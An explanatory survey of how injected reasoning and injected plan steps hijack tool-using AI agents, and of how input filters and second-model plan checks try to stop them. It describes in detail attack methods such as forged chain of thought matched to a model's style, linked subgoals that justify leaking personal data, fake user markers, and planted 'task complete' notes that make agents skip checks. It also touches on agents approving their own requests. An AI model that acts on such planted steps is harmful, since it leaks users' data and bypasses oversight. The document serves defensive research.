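# Injected reasoning and plan steps in AI agents: filtering inputs and checking plans with a second model

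## How an agent plans, and what an injected step is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. It may search the web, open files, run code or send messages, and after each result it works out what to do next. It writes down its reasoning, splits the task into smaller steps and reviews its progress, and this text becomes part of what it reads before its next move. An injected step is a piece of reasoning, a subgoal or a self-assessment that an outsider has inserted into that text. The agent may act on it as though it were its own. Defenders mostly try screening text before the agent reads it and having a second model judge a plan or an action before the agent carries it out.

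### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls in a long job.

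The model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the agent "remembers" only what the program sends again. All the text the model reads before producing its next output is its context. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt plus the latest items, including the model's own earlier reasoning. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. A sentence that enters the context at the second step can therefore still influence the model at the twentieth.

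Take a harmless case. A user asks an assistant to find a vegetarian lasagne recipe for six people and make a shopping list. The assistant writes a plan:

1. Search the web for vegetarian lasagne recipes.
2. Open the most promising page and read the recipe.
3. Write a shopping list with quantities for six.

The first query to the model produces a search, and the results go into the context. The second produces a request to open one of the pages. The recipe serves four, so the model writes a note to multiply everything by one and a half, and on the next query it writes the list. The model multiplies the quantities because the note is in the context when it writes them, although nobody told it to.

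### Reasoning that the model reads back

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts goes by the name chain of thought. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, joined it to tool use in a pattern that many agents still follow: thought, action, observation, then another thought. Their formal description is short. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the observations and actions so far. Normally it picks its next action from a set $A$ of things it can do in the world. ReAct enlarges the set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that writing a thought counts as an action too. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ changes nothing outside and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context:

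$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought affects the agent only in this way, and the equation doesn't record where the thought came from. Yao and colleagues counted it as an advantage that a person can correct an agent mid-task by editing its thoughts, but an outsider who can edit them gets the same control. Their error analysis also shows that text in the context can mislead an agent even without an attacker. They read a sample of failed runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, which derailed the reasoning that followed. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

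An agent's thoughts serve several purposes, and the security literature has names for those an attacker might imitate. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists subgoal decomposition (dividing a main goal into smaller tasks) and reflection (evaluating past actions and their results to decide on future ones). Reflection often includes self-criticism, in which the agent looks for mistakes in its own reasoning. The lasagne plan is an example of subgoal decomposition, and noticing that the recipe serves four is a simple example of reflection. The guide also lists memory, which may last for one session or persist across many.

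Agents differ in where they keep the plan. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents that operate a web browser. Browser-use has no separate planning layer and chooses one step at a time, based on the user's goal and the record of what has happened. Agent-E has a planner that writes an ordered list of subtasks and hands them to a second component, which operates the browser. After each subtask, the planner checks progress against the list and adjusts the list if needed. Codex falls between the two, with a single model that can call a built-in tool to update its task plan. A stored plan is a specific object that a defender can inspect and an attacker can alter.

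### Labels for who is speaking

Everything in the context reaches the model as one stream of text. To keep the sources apart, the surrounding software wraps each part in markers that give it a role. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, names five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (output from a program) (OpenAI, 2025). System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text are listed under "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking source has delegated authority to them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still describes authority levels as the way to settle conflicts between instructions.

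The model's own messages rank as low as a web page, but that ranking applies only to instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that text marked as tool output is outside content, which the model should consider but never obey. The model is meant to trust and act on text marked as its own reasoning, since otherwise it would have to re-argue every conclusion at every step and a chain of thought would be useless. Reasoning therefore needs no authority to give orders, because it shapes the next action by supplying the premises for it.

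The application sets the role label, so the label can be wrong if the application is mistaken or compromised. According to the Model Spec, developers can also submit assistant messages that the model never produced. Models also fail to go by the label even when it is right. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for when a model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like.

### Prompt injection, and steps that give no orders

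Prompt injection is any attack in which an agent treats text with little authority as if it had more. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in the user's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, they are in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see them. The US standards agency NIST also calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists stealing the user's data and getting the agent to run malicious code as typical aims.

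In practice, it can be hard to tell a user's own instructions from text the user has pasted in. In one example in the Model Spec, a user pastes an article into a request, with an unrelated instruction at the end. The text is labelled as the user's, though the user did not write it and may not have read it. The recommended behaviour is to do the obvious task and ask about the instruction.

An injected step need not be phrased as a command, though most people picture prompt injections that way and much defensive effort goes into spotting commands. In the lasagne task, a command planted on the recipe page would tell the assistant to drop what it was doing. An injected step would read like a note the assistant might have written. It could be a remark that the plan has a fourth item, such as recommending a particular grocery app, which adds to what the agent thinks it has decided to do. Or it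 could be a progress note recording that a check has already taken place, which removes a reason for caution. Filtering on grammar is also difficult because legitimate recipes contain commands, such as "preheat the oven".

### Which part of the context each attack changes

Patlan and colleagues supply a notation that keeps the cases apart. They write the agent's context at time $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

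where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is external data such as web pages and tool results, $k$ is fixed knowledge (the system prompt and the agent's code come under this), and $h_t$ is the history of the interaction. For an agent like Agent-E they add the stored plan $P$. The model turns this context into a probability for each possible sequence of actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. The action changes the world and the context, and the cycle starts again. An attack adds some text, $\delta$, to one of the components. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for that addition, and a bound on the size of $\delta$ reflects the fact that attackers rarely get to rewrite everything.

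| Kind of injection | Component altered | Corrupted context | In the lasagne task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | User prompt | $(p \oplus \delta, d, k, h)$ | The request contains the extra text |
| Indirect prompt injection | External data | $(p, d \oplus \delta, k, h)$ | The recipe page contains it |
| Memory injection | History | $(p, d, k, h \oplus \delta)$ | The saved record of earlier work contains it |
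| Plan injection | Stored plan | $(p, d, k, h, P \oplus \delta)$ | The three-step plan has acquired a fourth step |

Memory injection can be direct, where the attacker edits the stored record, or indirect, where planted text enters by another route and the agent's own software copies it into the history. The indirect form matters to a defender because text that a filter could have examined on a web page on Monday may be in the agent's memory on Tuesday, with no record that it came from a page. None of the four attacks alters $k$, though Patlan and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoning the knowledge bases that agents consult.

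The notation records only where text is placed, so forged reasoning on a recipe page sits in $d$ even though it reads like the agent's earlier output, which goes in $h$. A single piece of text can therefore be both an "indirect prompt injection" and an "injected step". Plan injection is the special case in which the injected step sits among the agent's real steps. Patlan and colleagues tested how often plan injection works and found that defences written for web content did little to stop it.

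### OWASP's five scenarios

OWASP groups attacks on planning under the heading "Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation", and traces them to the lack of separation between data and instructions in AI agents. Version 1.1 of the guide, from December 2025, gives five scenarios:

- Gradual plan injection: an attacker adds small subgoals bit by bit, and the agent drifts away from its objective while its reasoning goes on looking logical.
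- Direct plan injection: an attacker tells a chatbot to disregard its instructions and chain its tools together for some unauthorised purpose.
- Indirect plan injection: the output of a malicious tool contains hidden instructions, which the agent mistakes for part of its goal.
- Reflection loop trap: an attacker sets off endless or very deep self-analysis, which uses up resources and keeps the agent from deciding anything.
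- Meta-learning vulnerability injection: an attacker tampers with the way an agent improves itself, so that its decisions get worse over time.

Only direct plan injection is plainly a command. In gradual injection, each subgoal may look fine on its own. The reflection trap need not involve a forbidden action; the lasagne assistant, for example, would never get to the shopping list. The guide also uses "plan injection" more loosely than Patlan and colleagues do. Its direct version is ordinary prompt injection aimed at planning and doesn't involve tampering with a stored plan. The narrower sense is more useful to a defender because it identifies the stored plan as something to protect.

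OWASP recommends countering this whole group of threats by validating plans, limiting reflection and having "another model check the agent" for significant departures from its goal. A longer playbook adds restricted tool access, a count of how often an agent tries to change its goals, and logs that nobody can alter. The brief wording on the second model doesn't specify whether that model checks a plan before the agent acts on it or audits behaviour afterwards, what it should read, or what happens when it raises a flag.

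The guide lists things that could go wrong and sensible responses, but it gives no figures for how often any scenario succeeds or how much any response helps. OWASP (2025) described version 1.1 as a minor update to align the guide with its new Top 10 for agentic applications. The foundation's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, has similar limits. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Such a ranking is good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but weak evidence of how often those things happen.

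### Three error rates

Researchers commonly use three rates to judge a defence. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter or check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

Suppose a filter screens recipe pages for the lasagne assistant. Testers give it 200 harmless pages and it blocks 10, so the false positive rate is 5%. They then give it 50 pages with injected steps and it lets 5 through, so the false negative rate is 10%. The attack success rate will usually be lower than the false negative rate, because the agent may ignore some of what it reads. If the agent acts on the injected steps in 2 of those 5 pages, the attack success rate is 2 in 50, or 4%.

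Researchers choose their own definition of a successful attack, so two studies can report different rates for much the same behaviour. In their trials on stealing personal data, Patlan and colleagues counted a partial success when the agent reached the attacker's tool and a full success only when all the private data had gone out.

Even a small false positive rate can make a filter impractical when few pages contain injected steps. If the assistant reads 10,000 pages and 10 contain an injected step, a filter with the rates above catches 9 of the 10 but also blocks about 500 harmless pages, so fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms are real. People reviewing those alarms will soon stop checking them carefully.

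A low attack success rate understates the risk, since attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success and attempts are independent, 50 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. In a competition that NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

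## Finding where false reasoning enters the chain of thought

False reasoning can enter an agent's chain of thought in two ways. The agent may read text that resembles its own notes and treat it as something it has already worked out. Or it may read an ordinary instruction, write a thought that adopts it, and then follow that thought. In the lasagne task, the planted remark about a grocery app was worded like one of the assistant's notes. The page could instead have asked readers to recommend the app, and the assistant could have written that down as its next step. A defender can look for imitation notes in the page, but an adopted instruction becomes false reasoning only in what the assistant writes after reading it.

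### Measuring role confusion

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one, called its hidden state. Ye and colleagues used hidden states to find out which source a model assigns to each token. Their role probe is a simple classifier that estimates which role label a token is under from its hidden state.

Training the classifier on real conversations would have spoiled the measurement. Text under the user label usually looks like a request, and text under the reasoning label usually looks like analysis, so the classifier could have learned to recognise writing style and nothing else. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under all five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same every time, so the classifier could learn only what the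 label does to the hidden state. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, they define

$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability the probe gives to the token being the model's own chain of thought. "Userness" and "Toolness" work the same way for the other labels.

They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, and the user's and assistant's messages averaged 3% and 5%. When they deleted every label but kept the words, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, so its wording outweighed the contradictory label. The probe's training data contained no reasoning, so the wording must affect the hidden state in much the same way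 as the reasoning label does.

The gardening example is only one conversation, so a similar test used 200 real conversations and four open models, with the user's messages moved under the tool label. A command planted on a web page also reaches the model under that label. Average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never went above 20%.

The label would be a reliable guide to a message's role if models used it, because ordinary text cannot produce the markers around each message, even if it spells out the same characters. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a very small network could find the role of any message by looking back to the last real marker. But in ordinary training data, the marker, formatting and style nearly always agree. A model that relies on style gets the role right almost every time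 in training, so nothing pushes it to learn the secure method of checking the marker. The two methods give different answers only when someone makes the cues disagree.

An agent can be misled by text it wrote itself, without any attacker. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude, Anthropic's model, writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. Agents often need the user's permission before doing anything consequential, so an agent that makes this mistake can in effect approve its own request.

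### What forged reasoning does to an agent

Ye and colleagues tested the security consequences on an agent that could run commands on a computer holding a file of secrets. The agent's task was to summarise a web page containing either an ordinary injection (a fake user command to send the file out) or the same command with forged reasoning to justify it. They ran 100 attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file.

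Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26%. With forged reasoning, they succeeded 56 to 70% of the time on every model. The command was the same in both conditions, so the comparison is fairly clean.

A larger experiment in a chat setting tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The requests alone, and standard attempts to persuade the models, succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the user's message raised the success rate to over 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on three sizes of GPT-5. According to the June write-up, OpenAI's reasoning models had a very distinct reasoning style at the time, so the figures may not carry over to models with a less recognisable style.

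Two further experiments, also in the chat setting, separated the argument in the forgery from its style:

- To test the argument, Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with plainly absurd ones. Success was 60% with absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones.
- To test the style, they had another model reword each forgery so that it kept the argument but lost the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%.

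If the models had been evaluating the justification as an outside claim, the absurd versions should have done much worse. A defender who checks whether a planted justification makes sense is therefore examining the part that mattered least. Even small changes in wording can matter. In the June write-up, Ye and colleagues report that replacing one two-word phrase lowered success by 19%.

The probe readings fit this account. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the models' real reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts, original and reworded, by CoTness. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The probe uses only the input, so its readings could have predicted an attack's chance of success before the model generated any output.

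They found a similar pattern for ordinary injections in agents, using Userness as the measure. They placed the same harmful command in 212 different contexts, which varied in formatting and in what they claimed about the speaker. Across 1,000 attempts, the injection success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Contexts that explicitly stated that the text came from the user were 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% for Userness. So a model may accept a text's claim about who is speaking even when the source of that text is in doubt.

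This last result is a correlation, and surroundings that raise Userness might also make a command more persuasive for some other reason. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that the surroundings claimed. The rewording experiment is stronger evidence because they changed the style deliberately and success fell, though rewording a passage usually changes more than its style. They ran the probes on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are small compared with the best commercial models.

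### Thoughts that the agent does not take back

Role confusion explains how outside text can pass for reasoning. An agent can also adopt an ordinary instruction and write it into its own thoughts, and older work found that it rarely reconsiders afterwards. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) studied agents that follow ReAct's cycle of thought, action and observation. They planted a harmless request, such as a simple sum, alongside a harmful one. They called this a foot-in-the-door attack, after the psychological finding that people who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a bigger one.

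Ordinary injections succeeded in an average of 41.9% of attempts on four models of the time, and adding a harmless request for a sum raised this to 81.8%. The harmless request worked best when it came before the harmful one. To see why, Nakash and colleagues wrote the agent's first thought themselves and included the harmful action in it. Average success was then 87.8% without the harmless request and 97.1% with it. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini, from 9.3% with an ordinary injection to 95.4% with the harmful action in its first thought.

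Nakash and colleagues conclude that these agents do most of their judging while they write the thought, and very little afterwards. In some successful attacks, the agent expressed doubt about the request in its thought and then carried out the request anyway. The researchers suspect that training on examples in the ReAct format teaches agents a habit of following each thought with its action.

The numbers have two problems: another model made up the tools' replies, and the success rates exclude runs in which the agent's output was malformed. On Llama 3.1, for example, only 51% of runs with ordinary injections were valid, compared with 89% of runs with a harmless request. Counting malformed runs as failures would widen the gap in success rates on that model, so the main finding still holds, but the exact percentages depend on how malformed runs are counted.

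They also tried three ways of stopping the agent between thought and action. Asking the agent to reflect on its own safety did little, and ordinary injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded slightly more often (11.6%, up from 9.3%). A separate model that looked for signs of hesitation in the thought raised no false alarms but stopped few attacks on most models. A separate model that judged whether the thought was safe did much better, cutting attack success to 0–13% across the four models, with or without the harmless request. But it also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts, which would be a serious nuisance in an agent that writes dozens of thoughts per task.

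The four models are old, and none was a reasoning model in the current sense, trained to think at length before answering. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in open reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of a set of mathematics, science and coding problems, they prepared four kinds of bad reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated problem, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the problem, and an attempt at the right problem that contains a mistake.

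Yang and colleagues showed the models a piece of reasoning and asked whether it was helpful. Most models easily recognised rambling and irrelevance, and larger models did better. The models had much more trouble spotting mistakes, and did worse at that than at solving the same questions from scratch. When Yang and colleagues inserted the bad reasoning into the models' own chain of thought and let them continue, performance dropped for all four kinds of bad reasoning, including those the models had recognised earlier. The models tended to continue the inserted line of reasoning.

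Larger models were no safer against planted text. When the text was short, about a tenth of a full piece of reasoning, they were more likely than smaller models to continue with an irrelevant thought. Ending the planted text with a prompt to think again helped a good deal with mistaken reasoning, but the models still did worse than when they started without planted text. An explicit instruction to re-evaluate did not remove the larger models' disadvantage.

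Yang and colleagues wrote directly into the chain of thought, which an outsider usually cannot do, so their results show what happens after a false premise gets in, not how likely it is to get in. They note that some models call tools in the middle of their thinking, which brings outside text very close to it. In a separate test with harmful requests, larger models in one family were less robust than smaller ones when the attack was in the chain of thought, but more robust when it was in the user's message. A model that passes tests on its prompt may still do badly when the same material reaches its reasoning.

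### A public competition

Researchers who test their own attacks can show that a weakness exists, but not how useful it is to people who try many different attacks. The competition that NIST helped to analyse gives some idea of that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

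Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and let the participant fill in one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. These conditions made attacks easier than they would normally be. But most scenarios also made success harder by requiring the agent to both take the harmful action and give a final reply that concealed it.

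Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. "Fake Chain of Thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by telling the agent to stop thinking critically (4.1%) and offering rewards or making threats (4.0%). Fake Chain of Thought was also among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, against Claude models and against open-weight models.

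The ranking is weak evidence of which strategies work best. The lead over second place is only 0.2 percentage points, and some participants submitted many versions of one idea, so the attempts are not independent. Attempts also combined four strategies on average, so the 4.3% does not measure the effect of forged reasoning alone. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, those with forged reasoning succeeded 27% of the time, slightly below the rate for the three best strategies, which was about 30%.

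It may seem odd that forged reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time here and 56 to 70% of the time in the agent experiment. The two figures measure different things:

| | Agent experiment (Ye and colleagues) | Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | One design by the researchers, matched to the target model's style | Anything by participants that a model classed as fake reasoning |
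| What counts as an attempt | A finished attack | Every try, including early drafts |
| What counts as success | The agent uploads the file | Usually a harmful action plus a reply that conceals it |
| Target models | Reasoning models from OpenAI | 13 models from nine developers, ten of them with thinking disabled |
| Rate for comparison | 0 to 2% on most models, for the same command without forged reasoning | 3.2% for all attempts together |

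Style is probably a large part of the difference. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which would have made it hard to imitate a given model's reasoning. In the rewording experiment, forgeries without the right style succeeded only 10% of the time. Disabling thinking also matters, because a model that is not producing a chain of thought has no current reasoning to confuse with a forgery. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether the strategy would do better or worse with thinking switched on. They compared the two settings only on Kimi K2 and across all strategies, where the rerun attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without.

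The 56 to 70% figure is closer to what a capable attacker might achieve against an unprepared model, and the 4.3% figure is closer to what a crowd achieves by trial and error. Neither predicts the success rate against a particular product.

The reruns also showed that an attack's success rate depends on which model it had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model, at rates of 44 to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A defender who tests only with attacks collected from weak models will overestimate how well their system resists attacks.

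### Newer models

Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning, though their write-up gives no success rates. They think the models do this by discounting any text that reads like reasoning, including their own, rather than by getting better at identifying where text comes from. If they are right, a model that discounts its real reasoning benefits less from it. Its written reasoning also becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next, which makes it harder to monitor an agent by reading its chain of thought.

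Edelman and colleagues report figures for newer models, but they studied a different kind of imitation. Their attacks passed off text in a tool's output as a message from the user by copying the wording of a user's request and the look of the markers around it. A common problem in such tests is that a model may refuse a planted request because the request itself is objectionable, whoever makes it. To correct for this, they first measured how often each model carried out a task when the real user asked, and then how often it did so when the request was planted.

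| Model, from highest ratio to lowest | Ratio of planted to real | Carried out when planted | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 45% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22% | 35% |

A ratio near 100% means the model treated the planted request as it would a real one. Four of the six models were close to 100%, and Claude Opus 5 had a higher ratio than the older Claude Opus 4.8. In a second test, using only ordinary office and household requests, the attack succeeded over 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The conditions favoured the attacker because the planted text reached the model exactly as written, whereas a real tool might remove or alter suspicious characters first.

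Developers' own overall scores look much better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI put its GPT-6 Sol model at 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which means that roughly 1 indirect attack in 35 gets through. These overall scores don't show how the model handles forged reasoning or imitation of the user in particular.

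Newer models also go wrong in more varied ways than the gardening conversation suggests. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet in a conversation came from a tool, and varied the misleading cues. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake markers alone. So style is not always the strongest cue, and a defence that works for one model may guard against the wrong cue in another.

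Training a model not to rely on one cue can make it rely on the other. Edelman and colleagues built a tiny model and trained it in stages that imitate the training of a real one. After it had learned to hold conversations, it judged roles by content and ignored fake markers. When they then trained it to resist misleading content, it learned to do so but began to fall for fake markers. They also tested a full-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it against fake markers gave no protection against misleading content, and training it against misleading content helped only slightly with a few kinds of fake marker. This may be why models that do well on familiar injections still fail on new ones.

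The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true role, so it can try to detect injected text by comparing that role with the one the model seems to assign. Asking the model who sent each passage worked well at first, but failed once the planted text was also written to influence the answer. Edelman and colleagues adapted the role probe into a detector. They trained it on made-up conversations that were filled with random tokens and contained no attacks, and it separated clean tool output from successful imitations almost perfectly. At false positive rates below 1%, it caught more attacks than probes trained on examples of real injections.

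Such a detector requires access to the model's hidden states, which developers have but customers of a closed model normally do not. It also responds only when the model assigns text to the wrong role. If an agent correctly identifies a false statement as part of a web page but reasons from it as if it were true, there is no mismatch to detect.

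## Finding where false subgoals enter the plan

Many agents, such as the browser agent Agent-E, divide their work between a planner and an executor, which uses tools to carry out the planner's subtasks. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of security tests for this arrangement. In its travel example, the planner works out the dates, destination, party size and budget, then gives the executor the subtasks of searching for flights and hotels, comparing them and making the bookings. The planner sets the trip's requirements and can look things up, but only the executor can book.

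The executor receives each step in the plan as an instruction from its manager. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that executors treat such steps as already authorised and do not check whether a step needs the access it requests. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a related problem called "trust inheritance", in which the software that runs the tools treats the planner's output as already reviewed. If every part of the system relies on another to check a step, the step goes unchecked.

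Dong and colleagues measured how the position of an injected instruction affects its success. With two small GPT-5 models, harmful actions succeeded 82% of the time when the instruction was in the planner's first input, and 61% when it was in the message from planner to executor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the rates were 89% and 85%. The attackers in these tests could alter messages inside the system, so the rates show where an injection does the most damage but give little evidence of how easily an outsider could place it there.

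The plan is usually plain text, and nothing outside the model makes the agent follow it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that the agent stopped before finishing its declared steps in 38.1% of recorded runs. In one run, the first search failed and the agent answered without attempting steps two to six. An attacker can exploit this by planting a sign that the task is already complete, so that the agent skips the remaining steps, including any checks.

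### Three grades of injected step

Patlan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker adds steps to an agent's stored text. They altered the plan in Agent-E and the stored history in Browser-use, which has no separate plan. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini operating the browser for Agent-E. OpenAI has since replaced both models with stronger ones.

They distinguish three grades of injected step, and illustrate them with a recipe search:

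- An unrelated step has no connection with the task, such as sending the user's address to an outside website. Agent-E's planner compares steps with the user's request and usually rejects one like this.
- A task-related step stays on the subject, such as recommending a particular grocery app for the ingredients.
- A linked step uses an intermediate step to give the harmful one an apparent reason. The agent looks for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, needs the user's address to find the closest, and then sends the address to the outside site.

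The main test on Agent-E had four categories of 15 samples, and the researchers ran each sample five times. In opinion tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to express a chosen view, injected steps related to the task succeeded 94.7% of the time. Unrelated steps succeeded 70.7% of the time, and the agent would endorse absurd choices, such as a pop song as the most influential technology product. In factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% for related steps and 0% for unrelated ones. In advertising tasks, related steps succeeded 78.7% of the time. The agent can check a false fact, but not an opinion, against what it finds on the web.

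In the privacy category, the attacker wanted the agent to send personal data to an outside site. Unrelated steps never succeeded, while task-related steps succeeded 35.6% of the time and linked steps 53.3%. The increase from task-related to linked steps is 17.7 percentage points, or about 50%, not 17.7% as the paper's abstract states. The sample also seems smaller than the 75 runs the stated design implies, because 35.6% matches 16 successes in 45 runs but no whole number of successes in 75. If there were 45 runs, linked steps succeeded only eight more times than task-related steps, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

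A second privacy test also supports the ranking. Patlan and colleagues took 45 tasks on real websites from the WebVoyager collection and had a language model write each injected step to suit what the agent was doing. On Agent-E, task-related steps succeeded 20.6% of the time and linked steps 46%. On Browser-use, the rates were 19% for unrelated steps, 31% for task-related steps and 63% for linked steps. Agent-E's planner probably helped keep its rates lower, although the two agents differ in other ways and the attacker altered a different kind of stored text in each.

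To explain the ranking, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. Linked steps were fairly similar to both the user's task and the attacker's aim, while unrelated steps were far from the user's task. The comparison covered only the first fifth of the 45 tasks. Still, it suggests that a check which approves any step resembling the user's request would catch the crude attacks and miss many of the linked ones.

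### Is plan injection three times as effective?

Plan injection achieves up to three times the success rate of comparable prompt injections, according to the paper's abstract. This gap appeared when Patlan and colleagues added two prompt-based defences. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The "sandwich" defence wraps web content in tags and tells the agent that the content is data. The other defence adds safety guidelines to the system prompt, including a warning against misusing tools.

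With these defences on, prompt injection became much less effective, even when every page the agent retrieved contained the attacker's text. Linked steps in the stored text still reached the rates given above, 46% on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. This is expected, because the tags go around web content and the stored plan is not web content. The result shows that the defences left the plan unprotected, but it is much weaker evidence that a false step is more persuasive in a plan than on a page.

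The "three times" figure also has two meanings. In the workshop version of the abstract, it compares steps that fit the task with steps that don't, and the paper's list of contributions uses it similarly. The Browser-use results fit that reading well, since 63% is a little over three times 19%.

The attackers' access matters more than either ambiguity. Patlan and colleagues describe their attacker as restricted because it cannot change the user's request or the web pages the agent sees. But it can write directly to the agent's stored context, which is more access than most attackers have. Anyone can publish a web page, but altering a stored plan requires a way into the storage, such as a malicious browser extension, a poorly protected folder on the user's device or a compromised cloud service. Patlan and colleagues cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that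 exposed users' chats. Agent-E's plan lasts only for one session, so the attacker would also have to change it while the task was running.

The 46% is therefore the success rate once an attacker has access. If only one attacker in a hundred has that access, the attack will succeed less often overall than one that works 2% of the time and is open to everyone. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar contrast on newer models, with 48.3% success for attackers who could write to the plan and put the step back whenever the agent replanned, and 1.8% for those who had to go through tool output.

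### Changing the plan from a web page

Attackers who can't access the stored plan can still influence it if the planner reads outside material. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a research agent that splits a question into subtasks, searches the web for each one and uses the results to generate more. They planted documents that argued for a false conclusion and supported one another. In one example, the user asked about commercial nuclear fusion, and the agent added a subtask on an alternative technology that the planted documents promoted. Searches for that subtask then returned more of the planted documents.

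Pan and colleagues scored each final report by the share of its claims that matched the planted ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_c m(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

Here $m(c)$ is 1 if claim $c$ matches a planted claim and 0 otherwise. The weight $w(c)$ runs from 4 for a checkable fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. With five planted documents, the average score over 25 questions was 26.4%.

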